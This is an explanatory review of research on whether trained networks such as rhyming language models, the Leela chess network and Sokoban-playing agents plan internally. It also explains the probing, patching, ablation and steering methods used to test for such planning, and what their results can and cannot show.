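# Internal planning in trained neural networks: the evidence and what it shows about interpretability

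## What internal planning is and how it can be tested

A neural network plans internally when it forms a representation of a future action or word and uses it to choose the actions or words that come before it. Researchers have looked for internal planning mainly in language models that write rhymed verse, in the chess network Leela, and in agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Nobody wrote a planning routine into these networks. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, explains that language models learn their own strategies from data during training, rather than being programmed directly by people. If one of these networks plans, it learned to do so in training, and no design document describes how it does it.

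The evidence therefore has to come from the network's behaviour or from the numbers inside it. Mechanistic interpretability studies those numbers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's aim as working out how a network computes its behaviour, whereas ordinary testing records only the behaviour itself.

### Layers, activations and agents

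A neural network computes its output from its input in a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and passes the result to the next. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its list. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. The activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input. A plan for one poem or one chess position would therefore have to be in the activations, while the procedure that makes plans would have to be in the weights.

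Leela and the language models are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each position in its input. In a language model a position holds one token, which is a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break. Each layer adds to the list:

new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

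The attention output comes from attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. Each layer adds its results to a running total, so a researcher can examine what the total contains at any layer and position. Much of the research on planning does this at one carefully chosen position, such as the line break before the second line of a couplet.

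A language model produces text one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, one token is added to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. This procedure does not require the model to choose a word eight places ahead.

Leela takes a chessboard as input instead of text. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version of the network that has one input position for each of the 64 squares. Given a single board, it outputs a probability for each legal move. The complete Leela engine combines this network with a hand-written search procedure. Jenner and colleagues left that procedure out, so any look-ahead they found had to happen within one pass through the layers.

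The Sokoban agents were trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives rewards, and has its weights adjusted to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Some game-playing agents, such as MuZero, have a model that predicts what follows from each action and a search algorithm that uses it, while model-free agents have neither. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a model-free agent with a design called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). Its internal state is a stack of grids that match the puzzle's grid square for square, and it runs its computation three times before every move.

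### Three explanations for one couplet and one checkmate

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a couplet from earlier research on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have improvised or planned this line, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone. If it improvised, it chose each word to suit the words already there and settled on "rabbit" only at the last position, because the word fit the carrot and rhymed with "grab it". If it planned, a representation of "rabbit" was active before the second line began, and the model chose "like a starving" because those words lead to "rabbit".

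The chess case comes from Jenner and colleagues. White is to move and can win only by playing a knight to g6. Black must take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. How might a network find the knight move?

The network might use a heuristic. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, defines a heuristic as a domain-specific rule of thumb. For trained networks, it is useful to define a heuristic more narrowly, as a learned rule that maps features of the present situation to an output without representing the future. A rule that offering a knight near a hemmed-in king is often strong would favour moving the knight to g6 without representing the rook's later move to h4.

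Look-ahead means that representations of future moves influence the present move. In this position, the network would represent the rook on h4 while still computing its first move, and that representation would raise the probability of the knight move. Look-ahead can involve a single line of play, whereas search requires the network to generate several possible futures, evaluate them and choose among them. It would follow both the knight sacrifice and some quieter move to the end, compare the results and prefer the sacrifice. For the couplet, search would mean trying both "rabbit" and "habit" as endings and keeping whichever gave the better line. Jenner and colleagues claim only look-ahead, and they did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play.

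The three can also occur together. *Learning to Play* describes traditional chess programs as looking some moves ahead and then judging the resulting positions with a heuristic evaluation. A trained network might use heuristics in quiet positions and look-ahead in sharp ones, so evidence of one doesn't rule out the other.

Researchers also differ over what counts as planning. Bush and colleagues require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. Evaluating plans goes beyond look-ahead. Researchers who study language models usually drop that requirement and split planning into two stages. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines forward planning as forming, at an early position, a representation of a word that comes later, and backward planning as using that representation to choose the words that lead up to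 it.

One of their examples shows both stages. Given a first line ending in "a bird's wing", the model Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". The researchers then altered its activations to favour words that rhyme with "light", and it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The last word changed even though the alteration came many tokens earlier, which is a sign of forward planning. The words leading up to it also changed, which is a sign of backward planning. A model could plan forward without planning backward if it chose a rhyme in advance but the choice didn't affect the words before it. Even the choice between "a" and "an" can be evidence of planning, because a model that answers a question with "an" may already have chosen "elephant" as the next word.

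Maar and colleagues call this kind of planning implicit, because the plan exists only in the activations. A model that writes out its steps before answering plans explicitly, so anyone can read the plan.

### Four methods

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) used the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright", which a model might follow with a line ending in "night". With "fear" in place of "fright", the second line might end in "appear". In a toy version of this example, a network's activation at the line break is just two numbers, (2, 0) after "fright" and (0, 2) after "fear". Real models use far more; Gemma-3-27B, one of the models tested in the paper, has 5,376 per position. The rest of the toy network subtracts the second number from the first to get the log odds of an "-ight" ending over an "-ear" ending, the only two it can produce. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio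 between two probabilities, so 0 means 50 per cent each and 2 means 88 per cent for "-ight".

A **probe** is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one chosen piece of information from activations. The network itself stays as it is. A linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the activation, W is a table of learned numbers with one row for each possible answer, and b is a learned offset for each answer. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total to give probabilities that add up to 1. If W leaves the two toy numbers unchanged and b is zero, the scores after "fright" are 2 and 0. The probability of "-ight" is then 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 0.88.

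High accuracy can mislead because a flexible enough probe may learn the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes training the same kind of probe on a control task that it can solve only by memorising. A selective probe scores high on the real task and low on the control. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews such checks and reports that probes can extract a good deal of information even from random features of a network. Accuracy therefore means little without a baseline. Bush and colleagues compared their probes with probes given only the raw puzzle, and Jenner and colleagues used a copy of the chess network with random weights.

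**Activation patching** replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run and measures how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the steps. The researcher picks two inputs that differ in one key respect, runs the first and saves its activations, then runs the second while overwriting one chosen activation with the saved one. The rest of the computation carries on as usual. Barez and colleagues write the effect of replacing a component S on input x as

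effect = M(output without the replacement) − M(output with S replaced)

where M is whatever number measures the behaviour, such as the probability of a rhyme or the log odds of the best chess move. In the toy network, putting the "fear" activation (0, 2) into the "fright" run changes the log odds from 2 to −2. The probability of an "-ight" ending falls from 0.88 to 0.12, an effect of 0.76.

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Putting an altered activation into a normal run tests whether the original activation was necessary, while putting a normal activation into an altered run tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can disagree, because restoring one component does nothing if the output needs two together, and breaking one does nothing if either is enough. Some networks also have backup components that take over when another fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite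 a case in which the backup restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so a small effect from breaking a component is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

A patch may also disturb a network simply because the inserted values are unlike those it normally produces. Ma and Rui checked for this by patching in zeros, and then an activation from an unrelated sentence about sunny weather. Neither produced the target rhyme at more than a trivial rate, while the activation from the other couplet did.

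**Ablation** removes or neutralises a component to measure how the output changes. The researcher sets the component's activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. In the toy network, zero gives (0, 0) and the average gives (1, 1). Both leave log odds of 0, so the probability of "-ight" falls from 0.88 to 0.50, which removes the preference without creating another. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for a network, but they generally recommend patching over either. Ablation removes everything the activation carried, including unrelated information such as the language of the text. It can still be very precise when the target is small. In one experiment, Jenner and colleagues zeroed a single attention weight out of about 1.5 million.

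**Steering** adds a chosen direction to an activation to push the output towards a target. A common choice of direction is the difference between two mean activations:

v = mean activation over "-ear" lines − mean activation over "-ight" lines

new h = h + αv

Averaging over many lines keeps what the group shares and removes what is particular to each line. If the toy means are (0, 2) and (2, 0), then v is (−2, 2). Ma and Rui and Maar and colleagues both set the strength α to 1.5. That turns (2, 0) into (−1, 3), so the log odds of "-ight" are −4 and its probability is less than 2 per cent. Steering needs more data than patching does, and a large α can push a network into states it does not normally reach. Nainani and colleagues did not count a case as planning when steering turned the output into nonsense.

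### Four grades of evidence

Behaviour that suggests a plan is the weakest grade of evidence, because a large enough set of heuristics could produce the same behaviour on the puzzles a researcher happens to test. An agent might avoid a push that would make a puzzle unsolvable twenty moves later, or solve more puzzles when given extra computing time, as DRC agents do. Before looking inside such an agent, Bush and colleagues treat it as an open question whether it plans or merely has complex learned heuristics. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways.

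The next grade is a plan that a researcher can decode, usually with a probe. Decoding shows that the network contains information about the future word or move, but not whether the network uses it. For example, a second toy network could have the same two numbers at its line break but compute the final word from the activation at "fright". The probe at the line break would still give 0.88, but a patch there would have no effect.

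Real models often behave like this second network. Ma and Rui used a probe to decode the coming rhyme at the line break in large models from three families, but patching there had almost no effect in two of those families. They suggest that attention from the line break to the rhyme word may simply copy information across, whether or not any later step uses it. A probe can also succeed because the existing text predicts what comes next. A line that ends in "fright" makes "night" a likely ending for the next line, so a probe that has only detected "fright" will appear to have found a plan.

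The third grade is intervention, in which an experimenter changes the supposed plan and the output changes in the expected way. This rules out the second toy network and makes it reasonable to claim that the network uses a representation of the future. Intervention doesn't show whether the representation holds a particular word or only a sound, how the network arrived at the plan, or whether it weighed alternatives. Ma and Rui also worry about their own result, because a rhyme at the line break might influence the text only when an experimenter has planted it there.

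One successful patch is therefore not enough to establish a mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists four results needed before accepting an account of a mechanism: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. Jenner and colleagues provide patching and ablation results but no simpler replacement, and they list the lack of a precise description of the mechanism among their limitations.

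At the fourth and highest grade, a researcher can read the planning procedure from the weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, did much of this for a DRC network that plays Sokoban. They identified grids of activations in which a high value on a square means that a box there will move in a certain direction. They then found that the weights connecting those grids contain small patterns that extend a path one square at a time. Such an account explains where the plan comes from, which no probe or patch can do alone. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their account as partial, and how much of the network it covers remains unknown. Researchers also have to interpret what the weights do and check those interpretations with interventions, so in practice the fourth grade depends on the third. Finding a procedure in a Sokoban network is not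 evidence that a language model contains anything similar.

### Why planning is a demanding test of interpretability

Interpretability researchers have long struggled to tell when their explanations are right. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers validate methods by intuitive plausibility, hand-pick examples, and leave out baselines. An explanation can sound convincing while doing little more than restating the behaviour.

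The line ending in "rabbit" reads the same whether the model planned it or improvised it, so restating the line supports neither account. An experiment can help distinguish the two accounts because they predict different results. If the model already represents "rabbit" at the line break and uses that representation to guide the line, suppressing it there should change the middle of the line as well as the ending. If the model improvises, the middle should stay mostly the same.

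In games, researchers can check a decoded future move against a known answer. The chess puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used come with the best sequence of moves for both sides, and a finished game of Sokoban shows which way every box moved. Verse allows a looser check, since a rhyme narrows the last word to a set of candidates. Ma and Rui used a pronouncing dictionary for this and note that it misses some valid rhymes.

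The key lists only the correct moves, though, and a network might look ahead along a wrong line. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, because in the others they could not have known which wrong line to look for. They also dropped puzzles that a weaker network could solve, so their results cover positions where look-ahead was especially likely and can't be used to estimate how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play.

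If researchers predict, before running an experiment, where the plan should be and what an intervention there should do, the result can prove the prediction wrong. Researchers who find a result while exploring have usually tried many layers and positions first, so they have a hypothesis that still needs a confirmatory experiment, as Heimersheim and Nanda advise for patching.

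## Behaviour that suggested planning in game-playing networks

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. One careless push can make a level impossible to finish, though this may not become apparent until many moves later. Researchers use the game to study planning because a player who always makes the push that looks best at the moment will often fill one target and block the route to another.

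Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used Sokoban to test whether a network could learn to plan from reward alone. A program randomly generated levels with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid, so memorising solutions would help little on new levels. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step, with no separate reward for planning.

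### Several rounds of computation per move

Earlier designs for such tasks often copied the shape of a planning algorithm into the network, for instance by giving it a tree of simulated futures. Guez and colleagues left that structure out of their network, the DRC. It has D layers stacked on top of each other and runs the whole stack N times before each move. Each run is called a tick. The version named DRC(3,3) has three layers and three ticks:

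new state = f(f(f(old state, board), board), board)

Here f is one tick, which always uses the same weights, and the state is the set of grids that the network uses as memory. In each layer, a square combines its own values with those of its eight neighbours, so detailed information can travel three squares per tick. A separate connection supplies every layer with averages and maxima over the whole board. After the third tick, a small network converts the grids into a probability for each move. The state carries over between moves, so a computation can continue from one move to the next.

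Guez and colleagues judged planning by its effects. They held that an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from little data, and do better when it has more time to compute. Many definitions instead require an agent to deliberate explicitly with a model of its environment, but Guez and colleagues asked whether such a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly.

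### New levels and small training sets

After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99 per cent of levels that were not in its training set. A large ResNet, which has many convolutional layers but no memory between moves, solved 96 per cent, and a plain convolutional network solved 92 per cent. Three designs with built-in planning structure solved between 56 and 84 per cent. The DRC also learned much faster, solving 80 per cent of levels after 20 million steps, when none of the others had solved more than 25 per cent.

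If planning explains this success, the network should contain a general procedure for finding a route on an unfamiliar board. The plain network reached 92 per cent on these levels without memory or repeated ticks, which is a reason for caution about attributing the success to planning.

Guez and colleagues tested learning from little data by training networks on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels. When trained on 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels. For DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points. On levels with seven boxes, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5 per cent of its performance and DRC(1,1) lost 18.5 per cent.

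This test is based on the idea that the rules of a game are easier to learn than the right move in every position, so an agent that plans from the rules needs fewer examples. Good heuristics also transfer, though. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every square, so once it has learned to avoid pushing boxes into one kind of corner, it avoids such corners everywhere. Weight sharing can't explain the difference between the two DRC networks, since both have it. But DRC(3,3) has about 300,000 more parameters than the other network and does about three times the computation, and the comparison doesn't show which of these matters.

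A replication gives another reason for doubt. In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) trained a DRC(3,3) and a ResNet at the research organisation FAR AI. The DRC solved 42.8 per cent of a set of hard levels that earlier DRC agents had failed ten times in a row, and the ResNet solved 26.2 per cent. But versions of the two networks that did equally well on ordinary levels also did about equally well on harder ones. The DRC is therefore better at Sokoban in general, and its memory gives it no special advantage on the difficult levels that demand planning.

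### Extra time before the first move

The third test is harder to explain without planning. Guez and colleagues replaced the first few actions of trained networks with actions that did nothing. The board stayed the same, so the networks received no new information, but they had more ticks of computation before acting. DRC networks improved by about 5 per cent on medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network without grid-shaped memory did not improve.

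Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found almost the same effect. They showed their network the opening board several times before letting it move, and called each repetition a thinking step. The network solved 76.6 per cent of 50,000 medium levels without thinking steps and 81.3 per cent with six, which add 18 ticks. Further steps brought no more improvement. More computation was likely to help on these levels, because Guez and colleagues had built the medium set only from levels that defeated a DRC(1,1) whose memory they erased at every step.

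Although the average improved, the network did worse on some levels. Six thinking steps let it solve another 6.87 per cent of the levels, but it failed 2.23 per cent that it had solved without them. It solved 19 per cent of levels with a better score than before and 5 per cent with a worse one.

In one level that the network solves only with extra thinking time, its first moves differ. Without thinking steps, it immediately pushes a box one square to the right and then goes back for another, by which time it can no longer get a third box to its target. With six thinking steps, it starts with a different box and solves the level. Across all the levels the network solved only with extra time, the first three boxes reached their targets later than they did without it, and the fourth reached its target sooner. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues infer that without extra time the network sometimes finds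 a quick solution for some of the boxes and carries it out before dealing with the rest.

The effect appeared within the first 70 million of about 2 billion training steps. It then lasted on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. Over the same period, the share of medium levels the network solved without extra computation rose from 47.9 per cent at 100 million steps to 76.6 per cent at the end. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the network's heuristics improved, so fewer medium levels needed the extra computation. If they are right, the trained network uses both heuristics and a slower process, and the balance depends on the level.

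If extra time helps because the ticks improve a plan, the activations should contain information about later pushes before the first move, and that information should become more accurate from tick to tick. Bush and colleagues later used probes to look for this information.

Extra ticks may also help simply by giving the network longer to take in the present position, much as extra layers would, because detailed information crosses the board only a few squares at a time. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a short account of work at FAR AI in 2023, describes a network that learned to solve 9 × 9 mazes and could also solve a 33 × 33 maze when it ran for more rounds. Plots of its output suggest that it marked dead ends and spread the marks backwards, round by round, until only the path between start and goal remained. The mazes had no loops, so each had only one path to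 find. The network therefore showed two of the three signs of planning, coping with larger problems and making use of extra time, without comparing any alternatives.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also checked which levels needed more thinking steps, using A*, a standard search algorithm, to find the best solution to each. Levels with longer best solutions tended to need more steps, but the number of positions A* had to examine was only weakly related to the steps needed. That relation should have been stronger if the DRC searched as A* does, though the researchers note that the DRC and A* may rely on different heuristics. The results would also fit a process that builds a path piece by piece, which is roughly what Taufeeque and colleagues later found in the weights of the same network.

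### Pacing

On another Sokoban level, the FAR AI network walks down, up and down again without touching a box, then solves the puzzle with no mistakes. When it gets six thinking steps before its first move, it goes straight to the first box and plays the same solution.

Walking in a circle leaves the board unchanged and loses 0.1 points per step, but each step also gives the network three more ticks of computation. The network had no action for waiting, so pacing was its only way to get more computation without committing to a push. A six-step circle loses 0.6 points, while finishing a level earns 10, so reward training could reinforce pacing on levels where extra computation makes a solution noticeably more likely. On easy levels, pacing would lose points for no benefit.

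If pacing serves this purpose, it should happen mostly at the start of a level, before a bad push can do harm, and it should stop when the network gets the time another way. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues confirmed both predictions. Most circles began within the first five steps, and giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of those early circles.

The researchers also intervened in the middle of levels. Whenever the network was about to walk in a circle, they made it wait for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In 82 per cent of cases, it did not start another circle within the same number of steps after the wait. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the network then made exactly the same moves for at least 30 steps as it would have made after the circle, so waiting had the same effect as walking. Half of the training levels can be solved in 30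 steps or fewer.

In a later version of the paper, the team trained new networks that could choose to wait, and varied the penalty for waiting. The smaller the penalty, the more the networks waited and the less they walked in circles, while the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant. Some circling remained even when the penalty was small, so a small share of it may be accidental.

Together these experiments make a good case that the network uses pacing to get more computation, but they provide much less evidence about what it computes. The network might also pace without planning, if its heuristics scored left and right almost equally and it needed a few more ticks to choose between them. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Pacing Outside the Box*, compare the behaviour to people pacing while they think, but admit that the details of the internal process "remain mysterious".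 The planning account predicts more specifically that the network's plan is unusually poor when it starts a circle and improves while it walks, which nobody can check from the moves alone.

### Chess without external search

Leela's network passes each position through a fixed number of layers, so researchers can't give it more time in the same way. The behavioural evidence for look-ahead in chess comes from how well such networks play without an external search.

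In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play chess. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish, a leading chess engine that uses search, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The transformer learned to predict those estimates. To play, a program uses the transformer to score every legal move and picks the best, without examining any replies. In fast games against humans on Lichess, it reached an Elo rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level.

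Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between this network, Stockfish, Leela, and AlphaZero, the DeepMind program on which Leela is based. They tested Leela and AlphaZero with and without search. A policy network proposes moves directly, and a value network estimates who is winning. The puzzles required the complete sequence of correct moves.

| Player | External search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
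|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, full program | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, full program | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Leela's policy network is strong by human standards but far weaker than the full program, which also uses search. Under the usual Elo formula, the 566-point gap between them means the network would score about 4 per cent against the full program. The strongest engines still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a different scale from the table.

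The Leela network in that tournament was an older convolutional one. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) rates the policy of BT4, a newer transformer, 270 points higher than that of the project's best convolutional network. BT4's policy also solves more puzzles than the DeepMind transformer, according to Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024). Jenner and colleagues report that the policy network they examined for look-ahead has a Lichess rating above 2600.

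The transformer was rated 2895 against humans on Lichess but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost games that programs would play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had help from Stockfish in completely winning positions, where it tended to switch from one winning idea to another. When its five best moves all looked almost certain to win, Stockfish checked them and chose among them.

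The training data gave every forced checkmate the same score of 100 per cent, whether it took three moves or thirty, so training did not favour shorter ones. The drifting therefore does not show that the network has no plan.

Strong play does not show that a network looks ahead. Memorised positions cannot explain the transformer's success on chess puzzles, since only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, but heuristics also work on new positions. Jenner and colleagues point out that a network could learn to favour forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, from their geometry alone. Even solving a puzzle several moves long is weak evidence of looking ahead, because the transformer chooses again after each reply and may have represented only its next move.

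The training method doesn't show whether the network plans, either. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that their network learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. It clearly learned to predict the results of that search, but it might do so with heuristics. This is close to a case that Guez and colleagues had imagined five years earlier, in which a network imitates a planner.

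Ruoss and colleagues ran one experiment that bears on the network's internals. If a network works through a line of play layer by layer, more layers should help, so they varied the depth of a smaller model while keeping its number of parameters fixed. It solved 79.5 per cent of puzzles with 8 layers, 81.3 per cent with 16 and 79.5 per cent with 32. This fits look-ahead that needs only a moderate number of layers, but pattern recognition also improves with depth up to a point. The comparison also does not isolate depth, because the deeper models had narrower layers.

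## Future words that can be read from a language model's activations

Language models are trained to predict the next token, but their activations often contain information about later text, and researchers can decode some of that text before the model writes it. The model may have planned the text, or the later words may be predictable from information it holds for other reasons. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens from its activations, even though counting in twos requires no planning.

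### Four tokens from one activation

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the next token and the three after it from the activation at a single position and layer of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For example, the activation at the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in" might reveal "New", "York" and "City".

The researchers' simplest decoders were linear models, but their best one used GPT-J itself. They transplanted the activation into a separate run of the model, after ten artificial tokens trained to bring out the information, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. For the token after the next one, this decoder's prediction matched GPT-J's own more than 48 per cent of the time. A bigram baseline, which guesses from how often pairs of tokens occur together, matched it 20.1 per cent of the time. The decoder's accuracy was 26 per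 cent where the model's confidence was below 30 per cent, and 95 per cent where it was above 90 per cent.

The 48 per cent probably overstates how much information about future tokens the activation contains. When GPT-J predicts "York" in the second run, "New" is already in its input, and all the layers above the transplant contribute to the prediction. Without these advantages, the linear models scored about 25 per cent at layer 14, where the best decoder peaked, and this was only some five points above the baseline. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Although a transplant is an intervention, it shows only what an activation can produce in a new prompt, not whether GPT-J used that information in the original one.

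The information also fades quickly for tokens further ahead. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on general text in three models and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five guesses. Accuracy fell with each additional token ahead, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than guessing the most common tokens.

The gist of a passage may be easier to decode than its exact words. *ParaScopes* (2025) decoded information about upcoming paragraphs from small models, recovering about as much as a reader would get from five or more tokens of the coming text. The paper counts a model as planning if such information can be decoded from it, a definition that includes the model that counts in twos.

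### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two explanations for why activations contain information about future words. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help predict a later token, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. A model that works out 7 × 8 while it is still writing "the answer is" would be pre-caching. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later ones. For example, a model may recognise that a text is about French history in order to predict the next word, and the same information then helps it predict later words on the subject.

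Ordinary training can produce both. The model's loss, which measures its prediction error, is a sum over all positions, and later positions read the activations of earlier ones through attention. Training therefore adjusts the computation at each position to reduce the loss there and at every later position:

gradient = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ

Here ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, and θᵢ is the weights as the model uses them at position i. The terms with j = i improve the current prediction, while those with j > i encourage pre-caching. Wu and colleagues removed the j > i terms and called the result myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training doesn't shape those activations to help predict later tokens. The myopia gap is the myopic model's loss minus the ordinary model's. It is large if pre-caching matters and small if breadcrumbs are nearly enough.

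They first tried this on an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. At each position a small two-layer transformer receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It must output

yₙ = zₙ · [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) · xₙ

The efficient method is to compute and store sin(10xₙ) as soon as xₙ arrives, then add up the stored values when the switch requires their sum. The sine is useless at position n, so training does not reward a myopic model for computing it there. The model must instead compute ten sines at once from the raw numbers when the sum is needed.

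| Loss after | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

These losses are divided by p. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26, so the myopic models learned almost nothing about the sums. Linear probes could read sin(10xₙ) from the ordinary models at position n after the first layer, as expected if the models pre-cache. When p is 0.01, about 90 per cent of the sines are never needed (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), but the ordinary model still learned to compute them.

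The gap was much smaller in natural language. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million short passages. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, so the myopic model gave the correct token a probability about 11 per cent lower on average (e⁻⁰·¹² ≈ 0.89). A third version, which could not use earlier positions at all, had a loss of 5.33. Myopic training kept about 94 per cent of the reduction in loss that came from using context, which supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis for models of this size.

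The myopic GPT-2 was slightly better than the ordinary one near the start of a text but fell behind as the text grew longer. This is consistent with a small amount of pre-caching, which uses some of the model's capacity early in a text to improve predictions later in it.

To test larger models, the researchers further trained the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with one method or the other. The gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. However, these models had already undergone ordinary training, so the gap may partly reflect disruption from the change of method. The largest is also very small by 2026 standards, so the trend doesn't show how much pre-caching a current model does.

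The result was clearer for multiplication. An ordinary GPT-2 multiplied four-digit by eight-digit numbers correctly 99 per cent of the time, and a myopic one did so 26 per cent of the time. Padding shorter numbers with extra zeros improved the ordinary model's accuracy but reduced the myopic model's, which fell from 39 to 5 per cent on five-digit products. The ordinary model apparently used the positions of the extra zeros for calculation.

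*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes another source of features that don't help predict the next token, which it calls circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that training develops because it is useful at one position can also appear at others where it is useless. A feature that doesn't help predict the next token is therefore not proof of pre-caching. To remove circuit sharing, the researchers gave the model separate weights before and after a chosen position.

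The myopia gap measures how much a model gains from preparing for later predictions, and internal planning is only one possible form of preparation. Pre-caching can occur without planning, as when the model stores the sine as an intermediate result but does not use it to choose earlier outputs. Even myopic training could reward planning a rhyme if the plan helps the model choose the very next word of the line.

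### Properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tried to decode general properties of a response from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The six properties were the length of the response, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, the animal in a story, the answer to a multiple-choice question, whether that answer would be correct, and whether the model would judge a statement correctly. Their probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer.

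They tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the base models they were built from, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The table gives the range of Spearman correlations between predicted and actual values across the four models of each kind. A correlation of 1 means the predicted and actual rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Property | Models | Same dataset | New dataset |
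|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | Chat | 0.80–0.85 | 0.47–0.64 |
| Response length | Base | 0.41–0.64 | 0.23–0.35 |
| Reasoning steps | Chat | 0.67–0.82 | 0.47–0.66 |
| Reasoning steps | Base | 0.63–0.84 | 0.50–0.66 |

The probes beat random guessing on the other four properties, where guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time for the animal, 20 per cent for the multiple-choice answer and 50 per cent for the other two. When prompted to estimate the length of their own answers, the models were far less accurate than the probes.

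Dong and colleagues conclude that the models plan part of their response as soon as they read the prompt. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the probes detect the type of question or its difficulty. A question about the global ecosystem invites a longer answer than a request for a date, and a harder mathematical problem needs more steps, so a probe can predict these properties without finding a plan. The probes were less accurate on new datasets, which suggests that some of what they learned was specific to the original prompts.

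The researchers guarded against one shortcut. If a model must answer yes or no in the language of the question, a probe can tell "oui" from "yes" just by detecting French. They therefore asked the model for an explanation before its multiple-choice answer, so that the probe couldn't rely on the next token. The probe could still rely on the question, though, and the researchers left causal tests to future work.

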